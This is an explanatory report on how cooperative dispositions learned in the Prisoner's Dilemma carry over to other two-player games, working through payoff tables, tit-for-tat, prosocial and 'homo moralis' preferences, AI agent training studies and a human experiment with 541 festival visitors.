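# Whether Cooperation Learned in One Game Carries Over Correctly to Others

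## The games and what correct transfer means

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. In its best-known model, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players both do well if they cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. Social scientists and biologists have long used it to study how cooperation arises, and AI researchers now use it to train agents (programs that choose actions, some built on language models) to cooperate.

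An agent trained to cooperate in one game will later play others. In some, the same behaviour works just as well. In others, it wastes value or lets a partner exploit the agent, and in a few, "cooperate" has little meaning. Transfer is the effect that training, instruction or experience in one game has on behaviour in another. To judge whether transfer is correct, we need to be clear about what good play is in the new game and decide whose interests count.

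### Reading a payoff table

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Tanya and Cinque have been arrested for robbing a bank and are held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each of them the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences for possessing firearms. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual silence to mutual confession.

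A payoff table replaces the story with numbers, with higher numbers for better results. Staying silent counts as "cooperating" (with the accomplice, not the police), and confessing counts as "defecting". One player picks a row and the other picks a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
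| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so Row should defect. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row should defect again. Game theorists call an action dominant when it is the best response to everything the other player might do, as defecting is here.

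A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. The formal definition in the encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* requires each player's strategy to be optimal only against the strategies the others are using, so an equilibrium strategy may do badly against different ones.

The joint payoff is the sum of the two numbers in a cell. In this table it is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when one player defects alone, and 2 for mutual defection. The dilemma is that the only equilibrium, mutual defection, has the lowest joint payoff. More generally, a social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, even though all would be better off if all cooperated.

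### How the order of four payoffs makes the game

In a symmetric game, where both players face the same choice, four numbers fill the table, each with a traditional letter. R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate. S, the "sucker" payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. P, the punishment, is what each player gets when both defect. In the table above, R is 3, S is 0, T is 4 and P is 1.

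This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because T > R > P > S. The sizes of the payoffs matter for some purposes, but their order alone determines the best responses. Small changes to that order produce quite different games.

Swapping the top two payoffs, so that R is larger than T, gives a Stag Hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can slip away and catch a hare alone. A hunter whose partner is going for the stag has no reason to leave, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still one too, because neither hunter wants to wait for a stag alone. The remaining problem is whether the players trust each other to cooperate. Games with several stable outcomes, where the players must settle on the same one, are called coordination games.

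Swapping the bottom two payoffs instead, so that S is larger than P, gives the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other; swerving is cooperating and going straight is defecting. Swerving alone is humiliating, but a crash is the worst result. Each driver's best response is therefore the opposite of what the other does, and in the two equilibria where neither driver randomizes, one swerves and the other goes straight.

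Swapping the middle two payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives Deadlock, in which defection still dominates but both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. An agent that learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and kept cooperating in Deadlock would lower its own payoff, and if the other player cooperated too, both would do worse than if both had defected.

Four different payoffs can be ranked in 24 orders, but swapping the labels of the two actions doesn't change the game, so there are only 12 distinct symmetric games. An agent that has practised on one of them has seen a small part of the range. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from these 12 games and builds AI-risk scenarios on the six most studied.

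### Six games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma and then tested it on four other games. This report uses their five payoff tables and adds matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. C and D are the actions labelled "cooperate" and "defect", except in matching pennies, where they stand for heads and tails.

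| Game | Both C | Row C, Column D | Row D, Column C | Both D | Good play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Cooperate with a partner who will return it |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Cooperate unless the other will probably defect |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | Avoid the crash; over many rounds, take turns yielding |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | Match the other player; over many rounds, alternate |
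| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | Both choose "defect" |
| Matching pennies | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | Pick each side half the time, at random |

In the Stag Hunt table, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 4p on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. The two are equal at p = ½, so a player with no idea what the other will do is indifferent. In many Stag Hunts, the safe option is better for such a player, and game theorists then call hunting hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. The test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether T + P exceeds R + S. In its own example, where a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, the sums are 6 and 4. Here both sums are 4, so an agent that cooperates in this game has not shown that it would cooperate in a Stag Hunt where hunting hare is risk-dominant.

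In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Both outcomes in which they choose the same concert are equilibria with a joint payoff of 5, where the friend who prefers that composer gets 3 and the other gets 2. The letters R, S, T and P do not fit this game because the players get different amounts even when they choose the same action. Neither action is generous for both players, since C is selfish for Row and generous for Column, and D is the reverse. If both are generous, they go to different concerts and get nothing.

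In defective coordination, the labels are misleading. Mutual "defection" and mutual "cooperation" are both equilibria, but defection gives a joint payoff of 8 and cooperation gives 2, and both players do better under defection. If the other player picks C with probability p, the expected payoff is 4(1 − p) for D and p for C, so a player should choose D unless p is above 80 percent. The right choice is easy to work out from the payoff table, so only an agent that has learned to favor the first-row action or its label would get it wrong.

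Matching pennies offers no joint gain from cooperation. The row player gains 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the column player gets the reverse, so their payoffs always sum to zero. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the losing player would rather switch. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players randomise, each showing heads half the time. The important measure in such a game is exploitability, the amount an agent can lose to an opponent who knows its strategy. A row player who shows heads with probability p loses an average of |2p − 1| per round to such an opponent, which is zero when p is one half and one point when the player always shows the same side.

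### What a cooperative disposition might be

A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency that produces cooperative play. There are at least three different dispositions of this kind, and an agent that "has learned to cooperate" may have any of them.

The learned disposition may be a habit of choosing C whatever happens. It may also be a rule for responding to the other player's last move, such as the classic tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Or the disposition may be a preference over outcomes, such as caring about the joint payoff or, more generally, about one's own payoff plus the other player's multiplied by some prosocial weight.

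In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperative partner, these three agents all cooperate, but for different reasons. The agent with the habit cooperates because it always does. The tit-for-tat player cooperates because its partner just did. The agent that cares about the joint payoff cooperates because that yields a total of 6, while defecting yields 4. All three earn 3 points every round, and their records are identical.

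A partner who defects will reveal that a player is using tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat retaliates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between unconditional cooperation and imitation with a version of the game in which one player moves second and can choose a policy in advance. Both policies give each player R when the first player cooperates, but when the first player defects, an unconditional cooperator gets S and an imitator gets P.

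Even pairing an agent with a defector doesn't show whether it cooperates from habit or from a preference for joint payoff. Against a defector, cooperating gives a joint payoff of 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting gives 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that maximises the sum keeps cooperating, as does one that can only cooperate. In this table, cooperation adds 2 to the joint payoff whatever the other player does, so the two agents behave identically with any partner over any number of rounds.

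A wholly selfish agent that thinks ahead can also cooperate in every round if its partner plays tit-for-tat, so a perfect record of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't show that an agent cares about the other player. Defecting once earns the agent 4 instead of 3, but its partner then retaliates. In the next round the agent gets less than the 3 it would have had: 1 if it keeps defecting, or 0 if it goes back to cooperating. With these payoffs, always cooperating maximizes the agent's expected total if the chance of a further round is at least one in three.

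The differences between these agents show when the payoff table changes, as in defective coordination with a partner who keeps choosing D. The agent with the habit keeps choosing C, and both players get nothing every round. The tit-for-tat player gets nothing in the first round, then copies its partner and gets 4 points per round. The agent that cares about the joint payoff switches to D as soon as it expects its partner to choose D. When each kind of agent plays a copy of itself, two agents with the habit stay at 1 point each per round. So do two tit-for-tat players, because both open with C and then copy each other. Two agents that maximise the joint payoff can see that both choosing D is worth four times as much, but each still has to expect the other to choose it. An agent that has only habits or rules about moves cannot notice that the payoffs have changed, because those habits and rules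 don't refer to payoffs.

Tennant and colleagues used training signals that match this distinction. One was a penalty of 3 points whenever the model defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round. This is a rule about moves, but it is looser than tit-for-tat because it doesn't specify how to respond to a defector. Another signal was the sum of both players' payoffs, which looks like a preference over outcomes. But an agent can learn something simpler that earns the same reward, and the model trained on the sum chose C almost regardless of the game. Given the arithmetic above, this is unsurprising, because the model could not have learned the difference between choosing C and maximizing the sum from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

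### Correct by which standard

Transfer is correct when the behaviour that carries over does well in the new game, which can mean a high joint payoff, a high payoff for the agent itself, or good effects on people outside the game. These standards clearly conflict in Chicken, but their differences are easy to overlook in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two tit-for-tat players earn a high joint payoff and a respectable payoff each.

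If an agent always yields to a player who dares, the agent gets 1 and the other player gets 4. Their total of 5 is the highest joint payoff in the table, compared with 4 when both yield and 0 when they crash. In any single round, yielding to a player who dares is also the agent's own best response, since a crash would leave it with nothing. But always yielding harms the agent over repeated rounds, because an opponent who knows its policy will always dare. Over a hundred rounds, the agent collects 100 points and the opponent collects 400, whereas each would have collected 250 if they had taken turns daring. The total is 500 either way, so an experimenter who records only joint payoffs cannot distinguish a fair arrangement from one in which one player exploits the other.

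The joint standard can be designed to account for fairness. Cobben and colleagues compare three measures, which are the sum of the payoffs, the worse-off player's payoff, and the product of each player's gain over their lowest possible payoff. In the Chicken table here, the sum is higher for the lopsided outcome (5 against 4), the worse-off player's payoff is higher for mutual yielding (2 against 1), and the product is 4 for both (1 × 4 and 2 × 2). In their own scenarios, the three measures pick the same outcomes 90 percent of the time and differ only in Chicken. Using the sum or the worse-off player's payoff assumes that a point means the same to each player. The product doesn't need that assumption, because doubling all of one player's payoffs doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

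In this table, the lopsided outcome has a higher joint payoff than mutual cooperation, 5 against 4, but this is not true of every Chicken game. Mutual cooperation has the highest joint payoff when 2R is larger than T + S, and the order of payoffs in Chicken does not determine whether it is. Among the 379 Chicken scenarios in the same benchmark, mutual cooperation alone has the highest joint payoff in 61 percent, ties with the lopsided outcome in another 33 percent, and has a lower joint payoff in only 6.1 percent, as in the table Tennant and colleagues used. The order of payoffs does not settle the question in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, and some writers include R ≥ ½(T + S) in the definition to exclude games where the lopsided outcome has the higher joint payoff. All 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios in the benchmark meet this condition. An agent therefore cannot get Chicken right by joint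 payoff just by recognising the type of game; it has to look at the sizes of the payoffs.

Judging a cooperative agent by its own payoff is easier to justify when the agent acts for another person or organisation, called its principal. An agent that always yields in Chicken gives away its principal's money, time or security. Cobben and colleagues have their models advise one of the parties. In one scenario, built as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the client is a defence minister who must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Mutual restraint is best for the two countries together, but a minister who accepts limits while the rival quietly accelerates gets the worst outcome. The benchmark scores advice by joint payoff, which is reasonable for a study of safety, but the minister might well score it differently.

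Cooperation between the players can harm people whose payoffs are not in the table. Tanya and Cinque cooperate by keeping quiet about a bank robbery, and the bank and its customers have good reason to hope that they fail. Price setting by two rival firms is another standard example of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and there mutual cooperation means that both firms keep prices high and buyers pay more. In another story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over. The order of the payoffs is the same as for the robbers, but cooperation here is a fair trade that harms nobody.

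An agent that sees only the payoff table cannot tell the cap trade from the price agreement. With the numbers used above, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the players' joint payoff from 2 to 6, so it does more harm than good if outsiders lose more than 4 in total on the same scale. Working out the outsiders' loss requires knowledge of the situation, and the two-player experiments that researchers use to measure cooperation usually leave that loss out.

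## What theory predicts when a cooperative rule meets new payoffs

An exact description of a disposition is enough to predict what it will do with a new payoff table. Tit-for-tat, a habit of choosing C, and a concern for the joint payoff all lead to the same choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperative partner, but each goes wrong in at least one of the other five games, though not always the same one.

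### Habits and rules about moves

An agent that always chooses C does well in the Stag Hunt as long as its partner is also willing to hunt. Two such agents also do well in Bach or Stravinsky, where they always go to the same concert and Row gets 3 while Column gets 2, but only because C happens to mean the same concert for both players. If C meant each player's own favourite, they would go to different concerts and get nothing. Two agents that always choose C also get less than they could in defective coordination, and an opponent can fully exploit such an agent in matching pennies.

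The results of tit-for-tat depend on how play begins. Two copies that both open with C go on choosing C for ever. But suppose one of them opens with D, or slips once later on. Each then copies the other's last move, so the pair alternates between C against D and D against C. These are the average payoffs per round, Row's first:

| Game | Both open with C | Out of step |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
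| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Matching pennies | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slip reduces each player's payoff by a third. In Chicken, it helps them because they start taking turns, which is the best they can do. In Bach or Stravinsky and in defective coordination, the same alternation makes them fail to coordinate in every round. This continues for as long as they follow the rule, though a second slip could bring them back together.

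An opponent who knows that a player is using tit-for-tat can predict that player's every move. In matching pennies, Column wins when the coins differ, so Column can beat a tit-for-tat Row by switching sides each round, because Row copies Column's previous move. Row can beat a tit-for-tat Column by showing heads every time. In Bach or Stravinsky, a partner who insists on one composer gets that composer from the second round on. Tit-for-tat does better in Chicken, where a patient, selfish opponent does best against it by alternating between daring and yielding, which gives both players 2.5 per round. But against a driver who never yields, tit-for-tat crashes in every round after the first.

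### Adding the other player's payoff

An agent with a prosocial weight of *a* maximises its own payoff plus *a* times the other player's. If the other player cooperates, it compares R + *a*R for cooperating with T + *a*S for defecting. If the other player defects, it compares S + *a*T with P + *a*P. Rearranging gives two thresholds, which hold as long as R is above S and T is above P:

- The agent cooperates with a cooperator when *a* > (T − R)/(R − S).
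- The agent cooperates with a defector when *a* > (P − S)/(T − P).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, where T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both thresholds are 1/3. Cooperation is dominant above that weight and defection is dominant below it. In the Stag Hunt, any agent with a weight of zero or more joins a partner who is hunting stag. The second threshold is 1/2, so an agent with a higher weight hunts stag even when it expects to hunt alone. Its own payoff is then 0, but its partner gets 3 instead of 1.

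This last step depends on the exact payoffs. In the version of the Stag Hunt where a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, T equals P, so hunting stag alone doesn't benefit the other player. No weight on the other player's payoff, however large, will then make an agent do it.

In Chicken, the agent yields to a driver who dares if it places any weight of zero or more on the other driver's payoff. For it to yield to a driver who yields, the weight must reach (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2, which means caring twice as much about the other driver as about itself. Judged by joint payoff, yielding in that case would be wrong, because the total is higher when only one driver yields.

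Two drivers with a prosocial weight of 1 both want exactly one of them to yield and don't mind which, but they still have to settle who it will be. If they cannot communicate and both randomise as the symmetric equilibrium requires, each yields five times in six and they crash in one round out of 36 on average. Selfish drivers in the same position yield one time in three and crash in four rounds out of nine. The prosocial weight therefore prevents most crashes, but it does not ensure that exactly one driver yields.

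Putting weight on the other player's payoff helps much less in Bach or Stravinsky. At a weight of 1, both concerts are worth 5 to both players, so they no longer prefer different concerts, but each still has to guess which one the other will choose. If both choose by tossing a coin, they meet half the time, for an average joint payoff of 2.5. Selfish players who randomise in equilibrium meet 48 percent of the time, for an average of 2.4.

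In defective coordination, the weight has no effect. The two players always get equal amounts, so caring about the other player multiplies every entry by 1 + *a* and doesn't change the best responses. Two agents who expect C from each other will keep playing C and get 1 point each, however much they care.

In matching pennies, the other player's payoff is always minus the agent's own, so an agent that puts weight *a* on the other player's payoff maximises (1 − *a*) times its own. If *a* is below 1, it plays like a selfish player, and if *a* is above 1, it tries to lose. If *a* is exactly 1, the two payoffs always sum to zero, so it has no reason to prefer any move. An agent trained on joint payoff may then fall back on any habit it has, which an opponent can exploit.

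The thresholds also differ between Prisoner's Dilemmas. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, give an example in which T is 10, R is 6, P is 2 and S is 0. The payoffs are in the usual order, but the threshold is now 2/3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 1/4 for cooperating with a defector. An agent with a weight of 1/2, which cooperates unconditionally in the table used above, now has the preferences of a player in a game of Chicken. It defects against a cooperator, because it values defecting at 10 and mutual cooperation at 9, and it cooperates with a defector, because it values cooperating at 5 and defecting at 3.

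Repeating the game doesn't necessarily help such an agent. Two selfish players in this game can sustain cooperation through grim trigger, a strategy in which each threatens to defect forever after a single betrayal, provided the next round matters to them at least half as much as the present one. Two agents with a weight of 1/2 cannot, because neither would carry out the threat. Alger and Weibull show that for weights between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger fails however patient the players are. They analyse only this strategy for the repeated game, so others, such as taking turns, might still work. They also rework an older example by the economists Bernheim and Stark, in which two people repeatedly share goods. There, a weight of only 1/9 means the players need 40 percent more patience (measured by the discount factor) to sustain fair sharing.

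According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), a group of altruists can end up with a lower social payoff than a selfish group even in a symmetric game, but only if the equilibrium they reach is unstable.

### Asking what would happen if the other player did the same

Some people cooperate for a reason that has little to do with the other player's welfare: they ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, turned this thought into a formula. Write π(x, y) for the payoff from using strategy x against strategy y. Their *homo moralis* chooses x to maximise

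(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where κ (kappa), the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the agent's actual payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it ignores what the other player is really doing. The formula has already reached AI training: Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on choices computed from it.

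In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, a moralist facing a cooperator gets 3 from cooperating and 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ, from defecting, so it cooperates when κ is above 1/3. The threshold against a defector is also 1/3. Both thresholds are the same for the prosocial weight, so an agent's play on this table does not show which of the two preferences it has.

Moralists and altruists behave differently in defective coordination. A moralist whose partner chooses C gets 1 from choosing C and 4κ from choosing D, so it chooses D when κ is above 1/4. Two such moralists can't get stuck in the bad equilibrium where both choose C, but two altruists can, whatever their weight. Alger and Weibull prove the same result for groups of any size. In the Stag Hunt, a moralist likewise hunts stag regardless of what its partner does once κ passes 1/4. There is a finite threshold even when a hare's value doesn't depend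 on the other hunter. If a stag is worth 4 and a hare always 3, that threshold is 3/4.

The moralist does worse than an altruist when its partner will not switch actions. Suppose the partner in defective coordination always chooses C. An altruist would also choose C, and both would get 1. A moralist with κ above 1/4 would still choose D, and both would get 0. Alger and Weibull describe the same failure in a larger group, where a single moralist follows the better norm while everyone else keeps to the worse one, and this leaves the others worse off too.

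In Chicken, two moralists each yield with probability (1 + 4κ)/(3 + 3κ), by the general formula for symmetric two-action games in the 2013 paper. This probability rises from 1/3 at κ = 0 to 5/6 at κ = 1, so even a full moralist (κ = 1) sometimes dares, because the total payoff in the Chicken table is higher when one player dares and the other yields than when both yield. In the paper's own example, a game like Chicken in which two animals contest a resource, full moralists never fight, because the resource is worth the same in total whether the animals share it or one takes it all.

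In Bach or Stravinsky, what full moralists do depends on what counts as doing the same. If it means going to the same concert, each picks its own favourite, imagining that the other will come too, and they end up at different concerts. If it means "each goes to their own favourite" or "each goes to the other's", the best uniform policy is to toss a coin, which gives each player an average of 1.25. Alger and Weibull suggest two solutions for games of this kind. One is an outside device that assigns the players roles, which here would raise the average to 2.5 if both players read the roles in the same way. The other applies to repeated play, where preliminary calculations suggest that full moralists could randomise until they happen to coordinate and then take turns.

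In matching pennies, if chance decides who plays Row, any strategy averages zero against itself. The moral term is therefore zero whatever the agent plays, and a moralist with κ below 1 plays like a selfish agent.

### Which preferences pay over many games

If no preference does well in every game, a designer might ask which ones do well in which kinds of games. Economists have studied this question with evolutionary models, in which people act on their preferences, but those preferences spread according to the payoffs people actually earn.

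In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) found that the evolutionary stability of altruism depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Actions are complements if, when one player does more, the other gains by also doing more, and substitutes if the other gains by doing less.

In a simple game, each player chooses an effort level and receives a payoff of (A − *b* × other's effort − own effort) × own effort. If *b* is negative, the players are like partners, because each one's effort makes the other's more rewarding. A partner known to be altruistic works harder, and the other responds by working harder too, so the altruist gains. If *b* is positive, the players are like rival firms. A firm known to care about its rival holds back, the rival expands, and the caring firm loses. A mildly spiteful firm expands and gains because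 its rival cuts back. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, replies to Bester and Güth by Bolle (2000) and Possajennikov (2000) extended the model to explain stable spite in interactions where each player's actions harm the other.

The effort game comes from *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), which uses it to study overconfidence. More generally, the paper proves that in almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost any way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion raises that player's actual payoff. A player who is already choosing the best action loses almost nothing by shifting it slightly, but the opponent's reaction can bring a much larger gain. In the effort game, players who overrate the return on their own effort do better than players who judge it accurately.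 With *b* = 1/2, the bias settles at about 5 percent of A.

Heifetz and colleagues point out that this gives people a reason to hire delegates whose preferences differ from their own. An AI agent acting for a principal is such a delegate, so a principal who cares only about their own payoff may still want an agent that cares about more than that payoff. Whether the agent should be kinder or more spiteful than the principal depends on the game.

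Two conditions limit how far this result applies to the six tables. The opponent must be able to observe the agent's preferences, at least roughly, in order to react to them. Actions must also vary continuously, because with only two actions a small distortion usually doesn't change the agent's choice. For example, an agent with a weight of 0.1 plays the Prisoner's Dilemma just as a selfish one does. Heifetz and colleagues exclude such finite games from their theorem for this reason.

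When preferences are private, evolution favours selfishness if people meet at random. Alger and Weibull concluded that if people are more likely than chance to meet their own kind, *homo moralis* is stable, with a degree of morality κ equal to the strength of that tendency, which is 1/2 for siblings. This stable degree of morality depends on who meets whom and not on the payoffs. A person should therefore be equally moral toward the same partners when the payoffs change, but could be quite moral within the family and selfish in the market.

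*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* contests that conclusion. It gives a counterexample to the central theorem and a way to repair it, and shows that the result fails if players can randomise or coordinate on asymmetric outcomes. When players can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The objection matters for Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky, where the good outcomes are asymmetric.

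### Stag Hunts with a partner who learns

The strongest argument for a self-interested designer to give an agent a prosocial weight comes from the Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, considered a designer who controls only one of two agents that learn from experience. The other agent is selfish.

Suppose each agent hunts stag when it thinks its partner is likely enough to do the same. In the Stag Hunt table, a selfish agent hunts stag only if it puts that chance at 50 percent or more. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 1/4 needs only 20 percent, and one with a weight of 1/2 or more hunts stag whatever it believes. Its partner learns from repeated rounds to expect this and starts hunting stag out of self-interest. The prosocial agent then earns 4 points per round, whereas two wary,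 selfish agents would have earned 1 each.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a general version. In any two-player game with this structure, raising either player's weight enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. If either weight is high enough, mutual hunting is the only stable end point. In some games, though, no finite weight is high enough. In their first experiment, foraging always gave a payoff of 1, so no finite weight would make an agent hunt alone. Raising the weight still helps. If joint hunting gives each player 2 and hunting alone gives −1, raising an agent's weight from 0 to 1 lowers how confident it must be that its partner will hunt from two thirds to one third.

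Experiments using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward, confirmed this. In a pair, one prosocial agent with a weight of 1 helped almost as much as two did, though it did not guarantee success. With five agents, the effect depended on who was linked to whom. Making only the central agent of a star-shaped network prosocial greatly improved the group's chances, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone was linked to everyone. In a game where the lowest effort among the five players determined everyone's result, coordination stayed poor even when every agent was prosocial.

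In two of their video-game-like tests, whether a single prosocial agent helped depended heavily on what its partner happened to discover while learning. In the first, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it ripened, when picking it gave each player 2 points. One prosocial agent helped in this game because its partner could easily discover that waiting earned more points. In the second, a stag chased whichever agent was nearer and gored any agent that met it alone. Early random moves rarely brought both agents to the stag at the same time, so a single prosocial agent learned to avoid it, as other agents did.

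Peysakhovich and Lerer say the advice doesn't carry over to other games. In a social dilemma, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, and in a Stag Hunt, the agent would do better to play selfishly if its partner cannot learn to hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, a selfish learner facing an agent with a weight of 1 will learn that defection always earns 4, and the agent will get nothing.

### Predictions for the experiments

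The table below applies the derivations to four agents that would all cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The moralist has κ = 1/2. The entries for Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky in the last two columns are for single rounds without communication.

Defective coordination is the most informative test because it can reveal the habit when the partner always chooses D and the moralist when the partner always chooses C. A real agent may misread the payoffs or miscalculate, so its play across several games is better evidence of its disposition than one wrong move.

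| Game | Always chooses C | Tit-for-tat | Prosocial weight of 1 | *Homo moralis*, κ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates, even with a defector | Cooperates with a copy, retaliates against a defector | Cooperates, even with a defector | Cooperates, even with a defector |
| Stag Hunt | Hunts stag, even alone | Hunts stag with a copy, follows a hare hunter from round two | Hunts stag, even alone | Hunts stag, even alone |
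| Chicken | Always yields | Yields with a copy, crashes repeatedly with a driver who never yields | Yields to a darer, dares against a yielder; with a copy, must settle who yields | With a copy, yields two times in three |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Meets a copy every time, always at the same concert | Same, but after one slip never meets a copy again | Indifferent between the concerts, has to guess | With a copy, picks its own favourite 53 percent of the time |
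| Defective coordination | Stays at C | Stays at C with a copy, follows a partner who chooses D | Chooses D unless over 80 percent sure of C | Chooses D whatever the partner does |
| Matching pennies | Loses every round to an informed opponent | Loses every round to an informed opponent | No guidance, so exploitable if it falls back on a habit | Randomises like a selfish player |

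## Experiments with people who play several games

Experimenters have no written rule from which to predict a person's play, so they have to infer one. They can give the same person many payoff tables, or let people get used to one game and then change it. Participants usually earn money or prizes according to their points, so a habit that doesn't suit the new game reduces what they earn.

### The same people across four kinds of game

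Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, recruited 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Each visitor played 13 to 18 rounds on a tablet, each with a new anonymous opponent and a randomly drawn payoff table. R was always 10 and P was always 5, while T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. These payoffs cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Harmony Game. In the Harmony Game, R is above T and S is above P, so cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Randomly chosen colours stood for the two actions, so nobody could simply keep picking the one called "cooperate".

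People cooperated in 29 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds, 40 percent in Chicken, 46 percent in the Stag Hunt and 80 percent in the Harmony Game. They responded to the payoffs, but selfish players who calculated correctly would never have cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and would always have cooperated in the Harmony Game. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group people by their cooperation rates in each of the four games, and found that five groups fitted best.

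| Group | Share of people | Cooperates when | Games in which it mostly cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least as high as T | Part of the Harmony Game |
| Pessimists | 21% | S is above P | Harmony Game, Chicken |
| Optimists | 20% | R is above T | Harmony Game, Stag Hunt |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always | All four |
| Undefined | 12% | About half the time, with no clear pattern | None in particular |

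Optimists choose the action with the highest possible payoff, and pessimists choose the one with the better worst-case payoff. Envious players seem to want to avoid earning less than their opponent. In a Harmony Game where T is 9 and S is 6, cooperating earns one point more than defecting, whether the opponent cooperates or defects. But a lone cooperator gets 6 while the other player gets 9, so an envious player defects, even though this is certain to lose a point.

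These groups are hard to reconcile with a single trait of cooperativeness. Such a trait would rank people in the same order in every game, but optimists cooperate more than pessimists in the Stag Hunt and less in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, optimists, pessimists and the envious, who together make up 71 percent of the sample, all mostly defect, so that game doesn't distinguish them.

The trustful group comes closest to having such a trait, but it is unclear what the trait is. In a Chicken game where T is 14 and S is 9, a player who wanted the highest joint payoff and expected the other to cooperate would defect, because the two would then earn 23 in total instead of 20. Trustful players cooperated almost everywhere in the range, which fits a habit or a general faith in other people somewhat better than a concern for the total. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues could not settle on one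 motive either.

Several checks supported the grouping. It held when the researchers left out up to 55 percent of the players, and it disappeared when they shuffled the decisions between people. Still, each person's rate in a given game is based on only about four decisions, all made in one sitting. The study is therefore better evidence about the mix of people in a population than about what any one of them would do a month later.

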